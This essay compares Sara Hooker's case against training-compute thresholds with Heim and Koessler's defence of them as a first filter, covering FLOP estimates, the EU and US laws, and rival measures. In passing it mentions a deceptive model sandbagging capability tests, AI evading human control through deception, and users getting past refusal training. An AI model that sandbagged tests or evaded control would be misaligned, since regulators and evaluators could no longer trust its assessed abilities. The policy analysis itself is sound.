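# Is training compute a good proxy for the risk an AI model poses? Hooker against Heim and Koessler

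## Training compute, the laws that use it, and the 2023 case for regulating frontier models

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have used it to decide which developers have extra legal duties. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law imposes these duties, which can include notifying an authority, publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents. Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

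In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker asked whether a count of operations meaningfully measures risk and whether a fixed limit is an effective response to that risk, and largely answered no to both. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, had defended such limits a few months earlier in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024), and he replied to Hooker later that year with Leonie Koessler. Heim and Koessler hold that training compute is a crude measure but the best one available for a first sorting of models. If Hooker is right, regulators are assigning scarce staff to the wrong models while smaller and possibly more dangerous ones go unexamined. But a regulator who gives up the count would, if Heim and Koessler are right, need another way to choose, before training begins, which few models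 deserve a closer look.

### What the number counts

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each essentially one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP refers to the total number of operations and FLOP/s to the number per second, and Heim advises regulators to keep the two notations distinct. The 2023 US executive order set a threshold of each kind, 10^26 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster. A cluster running continuously at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

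For a language model, two quantities that the developer fixes in advance give a good estimate. Let N be the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training text. Training compute C is then roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations. For models that use only some of their parameters on any one token, N is the number in use.

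Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than three times the EU's limit of 10^25 and a little over a third of the American limit of 10^26. To reach 10^26 with a model of the same size, the developer would need about 42 trillion tokens.

The European Commission (2025) set out two ways to estimate training compute in its July guidelines. One uses the model's architecture, as above. The other uses the number of chips, the hours they ran and the speed they reached. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives two of the Commission's examples. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens required 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches the formula. A model with one billion parameters that used H100 chips for 370,000 chip-hours required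 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies about 5 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip.

Developers train models in stages, and a law has to specify which stages count toward its compute threshold. Pre-training is the first, large run, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training then shapes and extends what the model can do. It includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever scored well. Training thresholds leave out inference compute, which is the computation used to run a trained model, for instance when it reasons at length before answering. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that inference compute would be hard to include because the total would then depend on how someone uses the model as well as on the model itself.

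Pretraining loss measures how badly a pre-trained model predicts text it has not seen. Scaling laws are observed relationships between this loss and training compute, model size and the amount of data. As all three grow, loss falls along a fairly smooth curve, so developers can estimate a larger model's loss before they build it. Any inference from compute to risk starts from this curve, but it must also link loss to particular abilities and those abilities to harm, and both links are much less regular than the curve.

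### The 2023 case for regulating models

The case for singling out individual models predates the laws. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made it in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper published that July with 24 authors from AI companies, universities and policy institutes. Hooker was one of them, though the paper states that authorship does not mean endorsement of every claim. The paper also thanks Heim for feedback, so people on both sides of the later dispute contributed to it.

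"Frontier model" usually means a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Anderljung and colleagues narrow this to models that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Their examples include enabling a non-expert to design and make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented strength, and evading human control through deception. They chose "could" because many of the precautions they propose have to begin before anyone knows what a model can do. They thought no model had reached that level by mid-2023.

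The argument rests on three difficulties. The first is that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. Overall loss falls smoothly with scale, but researchers had seen particular skills, such as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, improve quite suddenly. Critics replied that the jumps were an artifact of all-or-nothing scoring. Anderljung and colleagues answer that all-or-nothing success is often what matters, because the solution to a mathematics problem is either right or wrong. New abilities can also appear after release. Users found that simply asking a model to reason step by step improved its results, and fine-tuning or access to tools can add abilities that no earlier test had revealed.

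Deployed models are also hard to keep safe. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, but adversarial users keep finding ways around the refusals. Even if users could not get around them, the same ability would still serve both good and bad ends. Copywriting helps both a company's communications department and a propagandist, and the developer cannot see the context that distinguishes the two uses.

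The third difficulty is that capabilities spread. Training an advanced model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build it. Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted the model's parameters on public websites. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, although later work suggested models trained this way are less capable than the ones they imitate. Thieves can also take a model before its developer has released it to anyone.

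Because of these difficulties, the authors want to regulate the model itself. Most AI rules apply to a use, such as policing or critical infrastructure, and bind whoever deploys the system there. These rules work poorly when nobody knew of the dangerous ability at release, when the most worrying users are criminals or hostile states whom a sector regulator can't reach, and when copies of the model are already circulating. The developer is the one party that every copy and every use can be traced to, so the authors want oversight to start during development and continue after release.

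They propose three building blocks:

- **Standards.** Governments, companies, academics and civil society would jointly develop safety standards and keep revising them.
- **Visibility.** Regulators would learn what developers are building, through disclosure duties, audits and protection for whistleblowers.
- **Compliance.** Means of enforcement range from voluntary certification, through an authority with power to fine, to a license for deploying or even developing a model. The authors reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities.

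Under the first standards, developers would assess models for dangerous capabilities before release, give outside experts access, match the conditions of release to the assessed risk, and repeat a lighter assessment regularly, for example every three months.

All this requires a legal definition of the models in scope, and training compute can help supply one. Anderljung and colleagues want developers to be able to tell before training whether the rules will apply. That counts against relying only on a capability threshold, which is based on what a model can do in tests, because the tests require a finished model. One alternative is to cover any foundation model (one that learns from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks) trained with more than, say, 10^26 FLOP. This rule is simple and objective, and developers can apply it in advance. It also tracks their ability to pay, since the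 paper puts the computing cost of such a run at nearly $100 million or more. And because compute correlates with the breadth and depth of a model's capabilities, Anderljung and colleagues see good reason to think that it also correlates with the likelihood of dangerous ones.

The same appendix sets out the weaknesses. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a given amount of training compute yields, rises as methods improve, so models below a fixed threshold become more likely to be dangerous every year. The authors suggest that a formula tied to benchmark results could lower the threshold, much as American statutes adjust sums of money for inflation. A threshold that adjusts automatically is called a dynamic threshold. Another developer might also take an openly released model from just below the threshold and train it further, past the threshold. To address this, the authors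 consider minimal rules on the open release of models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold compute.

They also consider a rule without a fixed number, which would cover every model expected to outperform the most capable one already shown to be safe. The problem with this rule is that a new algorithm or better data can make a model more capable in ways its compute does not reflect. They make no definite recommendation, and they expect any definition to cover too many models. They add that the whole scheme depends on the assumption that highly capable models will keep needing resources that only a handful of actors have.

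### The thresholds in law

Lawmakers adopted the idea quickly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, calls President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 the first living example of a compute threshold. The order set the threshold for reporting at 10^26 operations, and at 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data (Federal Register, 2023). Both figures were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce defined better technical conditions. Heim wrote in April 2024 that no publicly known model had passed the general threshold, but that one appeared to have passed the biological one. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025).

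| Law | Threshold | Post-training compute | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological-sequence models | Left open | No longer in force since 20 January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | Counts | Applies since 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Counts | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Counts | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

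The EU's threshold is ten times lower than the American ones. Under the consolidated text of July 2026, available as the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its provider takes on the duties for models with systemic risk. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can amend the figure. Whether the threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26 was disputed in 2026. It applies to "cumulative" computation, which under Recital 111 of the Act includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes a second threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which helps determine whether a model is general-purpose.

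California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a first bill with a compute threshold, in 2024 and signed SB 53 in September 2025. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the new law's threshold of 10^26 operations counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. This partly closes the gap that Anderljung and colleagues saw in further training by someone other than the original developer. The California Legislature concedes in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk too, and may then need further legislation.

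New York's amended RAISE Act follows California's law closely. Its definition, as reproduced by IRMI, likewise sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and then states what the count includes. The original Act covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to mimic a larger one, but the final text leaves them out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Both states also use a revenue test, applying the heavier duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. An executive order of December 2025 threatens both laws by directing agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine reported in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption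 Debate* (2025).

### The order of the exchange

Heim published the first version of the defense of compute thresholds on 5 April 2024, five months after the American order and before the EU had formally adopted its Act. Heim was responding to existing objections that compute indicates too little about capability and that any fixed number would soon be obsolete. The article treats the threshold as an easily applied initial filter that selects models for a closer look but does not determine what must be done about them.

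Hooker's essay followed in July 2024. It rejects the thresholds as governments had written them. It recommends a dynamic threshold, set at a percentile of each year's models, and an index that combines several measures instead of relying on compute alone. Heim and Koessler's joint version came out in August 2024. It names Hooker in the introduction and answers the essay, which the April article predates.

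## Hooker's case: compute says little about risk, and fixed limits will fail

Hooker argues that compute is a poor predictor of risk and that fixed compute limits will become outdated. The evidence for the second claim is much stronger.

When the essay appeared in July 2024, Hooker headed Cohere For AI, the research lab of the AI company Cohere. Cohere made two of the small models that Hooker uses as evidence, Command R and Aya 23. It also published a shorter version of the essay for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), the same month.

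### Smaller models catch up with larger ones

Developers have several substitutes for compute. Removing duplicates and poor text from the training data lets a model learn as much from fewer tokens. Instruction fine-tuning adds skills with little compute, as does distillation from a larger "teacher" model. Search tools or a longer context (the amount of text a model can take in at once) require little or no extra training compute. A new architecture can change how much a model gains from compute, as the transformer did for language after 2017. Hooker expects another such change because today's networks use scale wastefully. They learn common patterns early, and extra size mostly improves their performance on rare cases.

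The main evidence comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly released models. Among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, the best daily score rose from an average of 38.59% to 77.15% in about two years. Over the same period, more and more of the larger models on the leaderboard scored below the best small one. Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having 4.5% as many parameters.

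However, the figure in each model's name is its parameter count, and a compute threshold counts operations. Falcon 180B has about 22 times as many parameters as Llama-3 8B, but its developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta used about 15 trillion for Llama-3. The estimate of 6 × N × D gives:

- Falcon 180B: 6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP
- Llama-3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

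Falcon therefore used about five times the compute. A smaller model can even take more compute than a larger one. In the European Commission's worked examples for its 2025 guidelines, a model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly twice as much as one with 3.8 billion, because its developer trained it on about eleven times as many tokens.

The fivefold difference in compute still needs explaining. Falcon 180B came out in September 2023 and Llama-3 8B in April 2024, so Meta had seven more months of progress in methods and data. When a newer model beats an older one that used more compute, algorithmic efficiency has risen. Showing that compute matters little would require the same result among models built at the same time with the same methods. The Llama-3 models are evidence that compute does matter. Meta released a version with 70 billion parameters on the same day as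 the 8B version, and the larger model did better on the benchmarks Meta reported.

The leaderboard comparison is also uneven because it compares the best small model with every large one. Any badly trained large model therefore counts as evidence for Hooker's case, however many good ones there are. The best score also tends to rise as more people enter models and tune them to the test.

The objection to fixed limits is still serious. By the estimates above, neither Falcon 180B nor Llama-3 8B came near 10^25, so a general threshold would have treated them alike. But if a model trained with a fifth of the compute can perform better seven months later, models below any fixed limit will in time match those that lawmakers wanted to catch. Anderljung and colleagues had already acknowledged this in 2023. Cohere adds that a limit gives developers a reason to stay under it and improve performance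 by other means.

Hooker's later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, disputes the industry's assumption that more compute always brings better performance. By then Hooker had left Cohere's lab, according to MBI Deep Dives' *Scaling Law Skepticism*. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* reports that the essay reuses the same pairs of models and the same leaderboard. The same reservations therefore apply to it. Dubach thought Hooker was either early to an important insight or "about to be very publicly wrong".

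### Predicting loss and predicting abilities

A government that sets a limit at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP is in effect predicting that risk changes around there. Hooker objects that scaling laws, the obvious basis for such a prediction, have held up only for pre-training loss. When researchers plot scores on actual tasks, the curves are often irregular. Even for loss, some results have proved hard to reproduce under slightly different assumptions. Each data point requires training a whole model, which is expensive, so scaling laws are often fitted to fewer than 100 points. Small errors then accumulate as forecasters extend the curve, and lawmakers need precision over a much longer range than developers planning their next training run.

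Hooker mentions code generation as an exception because it has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have changed erratically. Governments would therefore get better forecasts if they named the risks and the time span they cared about.

This unpredictability counts against any claim that danger begins at a particular amount of compute. It is a weaker objection to ranking models by compute, because a regulator may reasonably expect surprises from the largest models without knowing what they will be. Anderljung and colleagues took it as a reason to start oversight early, whereas Hooker wants scientific evidence for a threshold before a government adopts one.

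### What the count leaves out

A compute threshold treats two models trained with the same number of operations alike, even if only one developer trained for safety. Hooker takes this as a sign that compute is the wrong thing to measure. Cohere adds that a threshold also leaves out the content of the training data and the setting in which people use the model. It compares a compute threshold to judging electrical danger by wattage, without regard to whether the current runs through a refrigerator or a dangling live wire. These are good reasons not to judge a model by compute alone. They matter less if the threshold is only a first filter, as Heim and Koessler hold, because the closer review that follows can cover safety training and use.

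The count also excludes inference compute, though users can improve results by having a model generate many answers and keep the best, or consult a database. Hooker cites an estimate that some of these techniques bring gains of 5 to 20 times. With a long enough context, a user could also supply sensitive biological data that was not in the model's training data.

A single compute limit also affects different kinds of models unevenly. Code and biology models typically need less compute than general language models. Multilingual models need more, because their languages have to share the same capacity. The developer of a multilingual model could therefore face duties that the developer of a biology model avoids.

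In mid-2024, neither the American order nor the EU Act specified how to count training compute for several common designs, either. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only some of them. An ensemble combines several models, and many products pass a request through a chain of models. Hooker cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and warns that developers will exploit whatever the definition leaves vague.

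The European Commission has since answered many of these questions. Under its July 2025 guidelines, providers should generally count all compute that has contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities.

| Point that Hooker found unclear | Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts models | Not named; the general formula multiplies training passes by the operations in each |
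| Merged or averaged models | Training compute of all the combined parameters counts |
| Ensembles and chains of separate models | Not named |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Every operation counts the same |
| Theoretical or actual operations | Actual: peak chip speed times average utilization |
| Continued training of an existing model | Compute behind the existing parameters counts too |
| Distillation | Generating non-public training data counts; training the teacher does not |

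The general formula mostly settles the mixture-of-experts case. Hooker asked whether to count every expert or only those active at one time. If providers count the operations they perform, the total includes every expert's training, but only for the tokens that expert processes. Chains of separate models are still a gap, because each model can stay below the limit while the whole system does more than any of them.

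Distillation is a wider gap, and the Commission deliberately left it open. A provider that generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100, but not the compute used to train the teacher model or to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. A small model can therefore gain abilities from a model far above the limit while staying far below it.

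The Commission counts low-precision operations the same as high-precision ones, a rule Hooker had criticized in the American order. Low-precision arithmetic usually yields a weaker model for the same number of operations, so the count overstates what such a model can do. The Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. A provider could honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP, under the limit, for a model that took 1.04 × 10^25.

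Hooker also worried about models that pass from one developer to another. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot know or estimate the original figure and the model already counts as a systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25. This gives modifiers a usable rule, but it would miss a modification that uses little compute and adds a dangerous ability.

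### Numbers without a justification

Hooker complained that none of the policies explained why the limit should be 10^25 or 10^26 rather than some other number. In mid-2024 no deployed model met the American limit, and only a handful would have met the European one. Meanwhile, models already in use were producing toxic text, false information and biased output, and some leaked private data they had memorized. Researchers had found that toxicity and memorization increase with scale, but they had found this in models far below either limit. Hooker thought governments should say openly why they were reserving their few technical experts for models that did not yet exist.

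Cohere describes the EU's figure of 10^25 as an approximation of the compute behind the most advanced models to date, and quotes the European Commission's view that capabilities above it "are not yet well enough understood". This rationale supports caution with unfamiliar models, but it isn't evidence that risk rises at 10^25. Cohere also grants that a limit above existing models makes sense if the aim is to address future risks. The complaint that the limits applied only to future models soon became outdated. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites estimates that by April 2025 there were about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 and two above 10^26.

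Hooker's example of a badly placed limit is the American order's separate one for biology, 10^23 operations. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it about sixfold, and many others were within a factor of ten of it. Hooker saw no sign that these models posed a decidedly different risk from earlier ones. The definition was also easy to avoid, because a developer who kept biological data below half of the training data would face the general limit, which was a thousand times higher. Galactica-120B and Llama-molinst-protein-7b both had biological abilities, but neither was likely to count as a biological model.

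Hooker reports no test of xTrimoPGLM for dangerous uses, so this evidence shows only that no danger was visible. Crossing the limit triggered a duty to report, so a false alarm does little harm. The loophole is the more serious problem, because it would let through models with the abilities the lower limit was meant to catch.

### Replacing the fixed number

Hooker would still have governments sort models, but by a relative limit instead of a fixed one. Fixed limits work well for blood alcohol or birth weight, where the distribution barely changes from year to year. For things that change quickly, governments often use relative limits. The EU, for example, sets its at-risk-of-poverty line at 60% of median income, so the line rises with incomes. Hooker proposes extra scrutiny for the 5 to 10 percent of each year's new models that rank highest on an index of several measures, possibly with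 general-purpose and specialized models ranked separately. Compute could be one of the measures, counted by a common standard. Others would include general performance and tests for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Governments would first have to state publicly which risks they meant, since that determines which tests belong in the index.

Kumar and Manning's forecast can be used to test the case for a moving limit. They projected that the world's total AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year, assigned 30 to 40 percent of it to training models for release, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. When they applied the method to 2020–2023, the actual model counts all fell within its 90% ranges.

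| Models covered | 2026: median (90% range) | 2028: median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, cumulative at year's end | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, cumulative at year's end | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

The totals don't exactly match the number of models that would carry legal duties, because they include models that nobody offers in Europe and leave out less notable models and modified versions of existing ones. The trend is still clear, and it supports Hooker. A fixed limit covers more models every year, and the number added each year is growing. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* forecasts a similar rise, from 10 models above 10^26 by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030.

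However, the limit that catches a steady number of models in this forecast uses compute alone. It moves with the largest training run to date and catches a median of 14 to 16 new models a year. A regulator can therefore keep a limit from going out of date, which is the problem Hooker describes, while still relying on compute, a measure Hooker distrusts.

A percentile threshold would be harder to run than a fixed limit. It covers a set share of models, so it yields the predictable number Hooker promises only if the total number of models is also predictable. Kumar and Manning drew on 296 notable models from seven years, or about 42 a year, of which the top 5 to 10 percent would be two to four. If every fine-tuned variant counted as a model, the same percentage would cover far more. Someone would also have to collect comparable data on every release, including those from small developers whom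 a fixed limit leaves alone. Even the largest models are hard to identify. Epoch AI searches benchmark rankings for high scorers to find models that may have passed 10^25 FLOP.

A developer also cannot know a model's percentile before training it. The year's ranking depends on what competitors release later, and an index based on tests requires a finished model, which is the objection Anderljung and colleagues raised to capability thresholds. Using the previous year's ranking would fix the cut-off beforehand, but a developer would still have to guess the new model's test scores. Kumar and Manning describe a version that avoids this problem. The regulator looks up the largest existing model at the start of, say, a three-month period, and the rules cover any model trained in that period with at least a tenth of that model's compute. Developers can plan for such a rule because they choose how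 much compute to use.

Every relative limit also has the weakness that a model does not become safer when others overtake it. If the largest run grows four- or fivefold a year, a limit tied to it rises just as fast, and a model that barely qualified one year would fall well short the next. Yet the limit should fall as efficiency rises, as Anderljung and colleagues had recognized. Kumar and Manning observe that the choice between a fixed and a relative limit depends partly on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier. A relative limit suits a regulator who mainly wants to examine what is new, but it is much less suitable for one who fears a specific ability, such as help with a biological weapon.

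Official advice has moved some way toward Hooker. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Li, Cuéllar and Chayes, 2025) calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and says lawmakers should be able to replace the metric as well as update the number. In Europe the argument has mostly been about the number. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, with work on the criteria for systemic risk left until later. In April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the limit within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI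 model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

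## Heim and Koessler's defence: a crude measure that works as a first filter

Heim and Koessler concede much of Hooker's criticism of the measure but still defend it as a first filter. They write that training compute is "only a very crude proxy for risk" and may in time stop being one.

### From computation to harm

More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Heim and Koessler accept that every link has exceptions. On some tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, although on a few of those tasks, performance improved again with even larger models.

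The link from capability to risk is especially loose because harm also depends on how many people are willing and able to misuse a model, whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and how well institutions cope with attacks and failures. Greater capability can reduce some risks, since a more accurate and robust model makes fewer mistakes, but people also rely on such a model more, so each mistake matters more. Heim and Koessler know of no data that show which effect is larger.

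Imperfect correlations weaken along a chain. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the strength of the correlation is 0.95 between compute and loss, 0.8 between loss and capability, and 0.6 between capability and risk. If the relationships are linear and compute affects risk only through this chain, the correlation between compute and risk is the product:

0.95 × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 0.46

Compute would then account for about a fifth of the variation in risk (0.46² ≈ 0.21). If compute and risk also followed a joint normal distribution, about 30% of the models in the top tenth by compute would be in the top tenth by risk. Choosing models at random would find 10%, so the filter would roughly triple the regulator's success rate but still miss about 70% of the riskiest tenth.

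The real correlations are unknown, and they depend on the models being compared. A law has to separate the largest models from small ones that took thousands of times less compute, and over that range compute is a fairly good guide. It is a much poorer guide when the compute of two models differs only fivefold, as with Hooker's Falcon 180B and Llama-3 8B.

### What compute offers a regulator

Heim and Koessler claim six advantages for training compute:

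- It tracks risk, though roughly.
- It is easy to measure. Developers can work out a single number from the model's design or from hardware records.
- It is hard to reduce without losing capability. A company can tune a model to do badly on a benchmark and keep its abilities, but with a given architecture and algorithm, less compute means a weaker model.
- Developers can estimate it before training, because they plan such expensive runs carefully. They can therefore have protections against theft in place when the run begins.
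- Outsiders can verify it. A cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the model or its data.
- It tracks cost, so the duties fall mainly on companies that can afford them. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a training run at about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26.

The cost figures assume that a developer can rent an H100 chip for $1.80 an hour, which Heim and Koessler call rather optimistic. The figures cover only the final large run, not staff or experiments. Heim and Koessler also cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a run at 10^25 operations would cost roughly half as much by late 2026, so a fixed threshold gradually reaches smaller companies.

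The claim about evasion holds only while methods stay the same. Heim and Koessler regard better algorithms as ordinary progress rather than evasion, which is fair, but either way a more capable model falls below the compute threshold. Distillation is a harder case for them, because a developer can choose it partly to keep the compute count low.

### The rival measures

Heim and Koessler also give a first-pass ranking of other measures. They rate training compute's correlation with risk as only "medium", below several of the others, and its advantages are practical.

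| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of evasion | Available before training | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium |
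| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium |

A risk estimate tries to quantify the harm itself. For general-purpose AI, there is little historical data and a huge number of possible scenarios, so the estimate relies on models and expert judgment and can miss an important danger. Heim and Koessler consider risk estimates the ideal basis for deciding on safeguards, but too laborious for a first test and still too immature to be the sole basis for any decision.

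Capability tests need at least a partly trained model. Small changes in a question's wording can change the results a lot, and a failed test doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. Companies can pick favorable tests, and a company or a deceptive model could deliberately lower the scores, which researchers call sandbagging.

Effective compute adjusts the operation count for better methods. If a new model needed 10^25 FLOP and older methods would have needed four times as much to reach the same performance, its effective compute is 4 × 10^25 FLOP. This would deal with one of Hooker's main objections. But someone has to choose how to measure performance. Loss is easy to measure but is a poor guide to practical abilities, while benchmarks are closer to practice but less regular. Published figures could also reveal a company's algorithmic progress to its rivals. Heim and Koessler call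 the measure highly promising but advise regulators not to use it for now.

The number of users is a good guide to harm from accidents and a partial guide to harm from misuse. But it is known only after release, which is too late if someone steals the model first.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that if regulators dropped the threshold and tested capabilities directly, every new model would need expensive tests, including thousands that nobody expects to be dangerous. Many startups, unlike large companies, could not afford the tests. This is a strong argument against testing every model in depth, but a weaker one against a cheap screening test for a few named dangers, which regulators could apply to smaller models as well.

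### Filter first, test afterwards

Heim and Koessler want cruder measures to trigger lighter duties. Crossing a compute threshold should lead to duties that are fairly cheap and easy to reverse: notifying the government, testing the model, assessing its risks and taking a few precautions such as better security. The test results are then compared with capability thresholds to determine which safeguards the developer needs. If the tests find nothing alarming, the developer can drop precautions that proved unnecessary.

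Heim and Koessler compare compute thresholds to the user threshold in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks they create. The authorities use the number of users to decide where an assessment is worthwhile. The assessment is still needed to look for harm, because reaching 45 million users doesn't in itself make a platform harmful.

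The comparison supports the two-step design better than it supports using compute as the first filter. A platform's audience is part of the harm the law is concerned with, since a false claim spreads further on a larger platform. Training compute is related to harm only through the model's loss and capability. Regulators also count a platform's users after it has gained them, whereas AI regulators want to act before a model is released.

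Heim and Koessler think most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute. They would deal with discrimination in hiring or education largely through rules on those uses, and with copyright and privacy through duties on every general-purpose model. This answers part of Hooker's complaint that governments were neglecting the biased output and privacy leaks of existing models. It leaves open whether governments have enough experts to enforce these rules as well as the compute-based ones.

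### Reading the EU Act as a filter

Heim and Koessler argue that European law already works much like this. The 10^25 threshold creates only a presumption, which the provider can rebut with evidence that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also amend the threshold or designate models below it, using criteria such as the quality of the training data, the number of registered users or a reach of 10,000 business users in the EU. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act describes the figure as an "initial threshold" that should change with technology and be supplemented with capability benchmarks.

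The Act also requires providers above the compute threshold to mitigate systemic risks. This fits less well with using compute as a first filter, because it goes beyond notifying and testing. Heim and Koessler reply that the codes of practice under the Act can and should make particular safeguards depend on test results.

On this reading, the EU's threshold is not the hard-coded limit that Hooker attacks. This is a good reply as far as the law's wording goes, but in practice the threshold's flexibility depends on the Commission. Bertuzzi reported that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to the update that experts and governments were urging.

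This defence is much weaker for risky models below the threshold. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, the tests can clear it and the developer loses some time and money, but a dangerous model that stays below it never reaches the tests. The Commission can remedy this by designating the model, but officials first have to suspect it, and its developer may have told them very little about it. Heim and Koessler rely on the premise that the models they filter out are "highly unlikely" to cause large-scale harm. Hooker disputes that premise, and the two-step design does not prove it.

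The EU AI Act also sets a higher standard than Heim and Koessler claim compute can meet. Under one of its recitals, thresholds, like the accompanying benchmarks, should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk, which a very crude proxy hardly is by itself.

### Where to put the line, and when to move it

A threshold above the frontier, which in 2024 meant 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, covers only models larger than any before them. Developers are least able to predict the abilities of these models, and Heim and Koessler consider them the most important to include. The American order set its threshold in this range. The EU set its threshold at the frontier, between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, which also lets authorities check what companies say about the most advanced existing models. A threshold between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP would give a wide margin of safety but would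 burden many developers whose models later prove harmless.

Rising algorithmic efficiency is the main reason to lower a threshold over time. But it also lets smaller companies and universities build capable models, and a lower threshold would bring many of them under the law. Heim and Koessler describe this as a possible dilemma. They see several reasons to raise the threshold: regulators may learn that large models are less dangerous than they feared, society may become better at defending itself, and cheaper chips may push more developers over the threshold than authorities can supervise. They concede that raising it for the last reason means accepting more risk.

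These aims soon require very different thresholds. A law-journal article that Heim co-wrote, published by the Institute for Law & AI, cites research suggesting that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a regulator who set a threshold of 10^25 in August 2024 would have had to lower it to about 1.25 × 10^24 by November 2026 to keep catching equally capable models. If the regulator wanted to follow the largest training runs instead, and these grew four- to fivefold a year, the threshold would have risen to between 2.3 and 3.7 × 10^26, roughly 180 to 300 times higher than the first. Regulators must therefore decide what the threshold is for before they can judge whether it is out of date.

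Heim and Koessler mention a dynamic threshold, tied to the compute of the largest model, as an alternative to a fixed one, provided that regulators can still correct it.

### Three claims that later evidence can test

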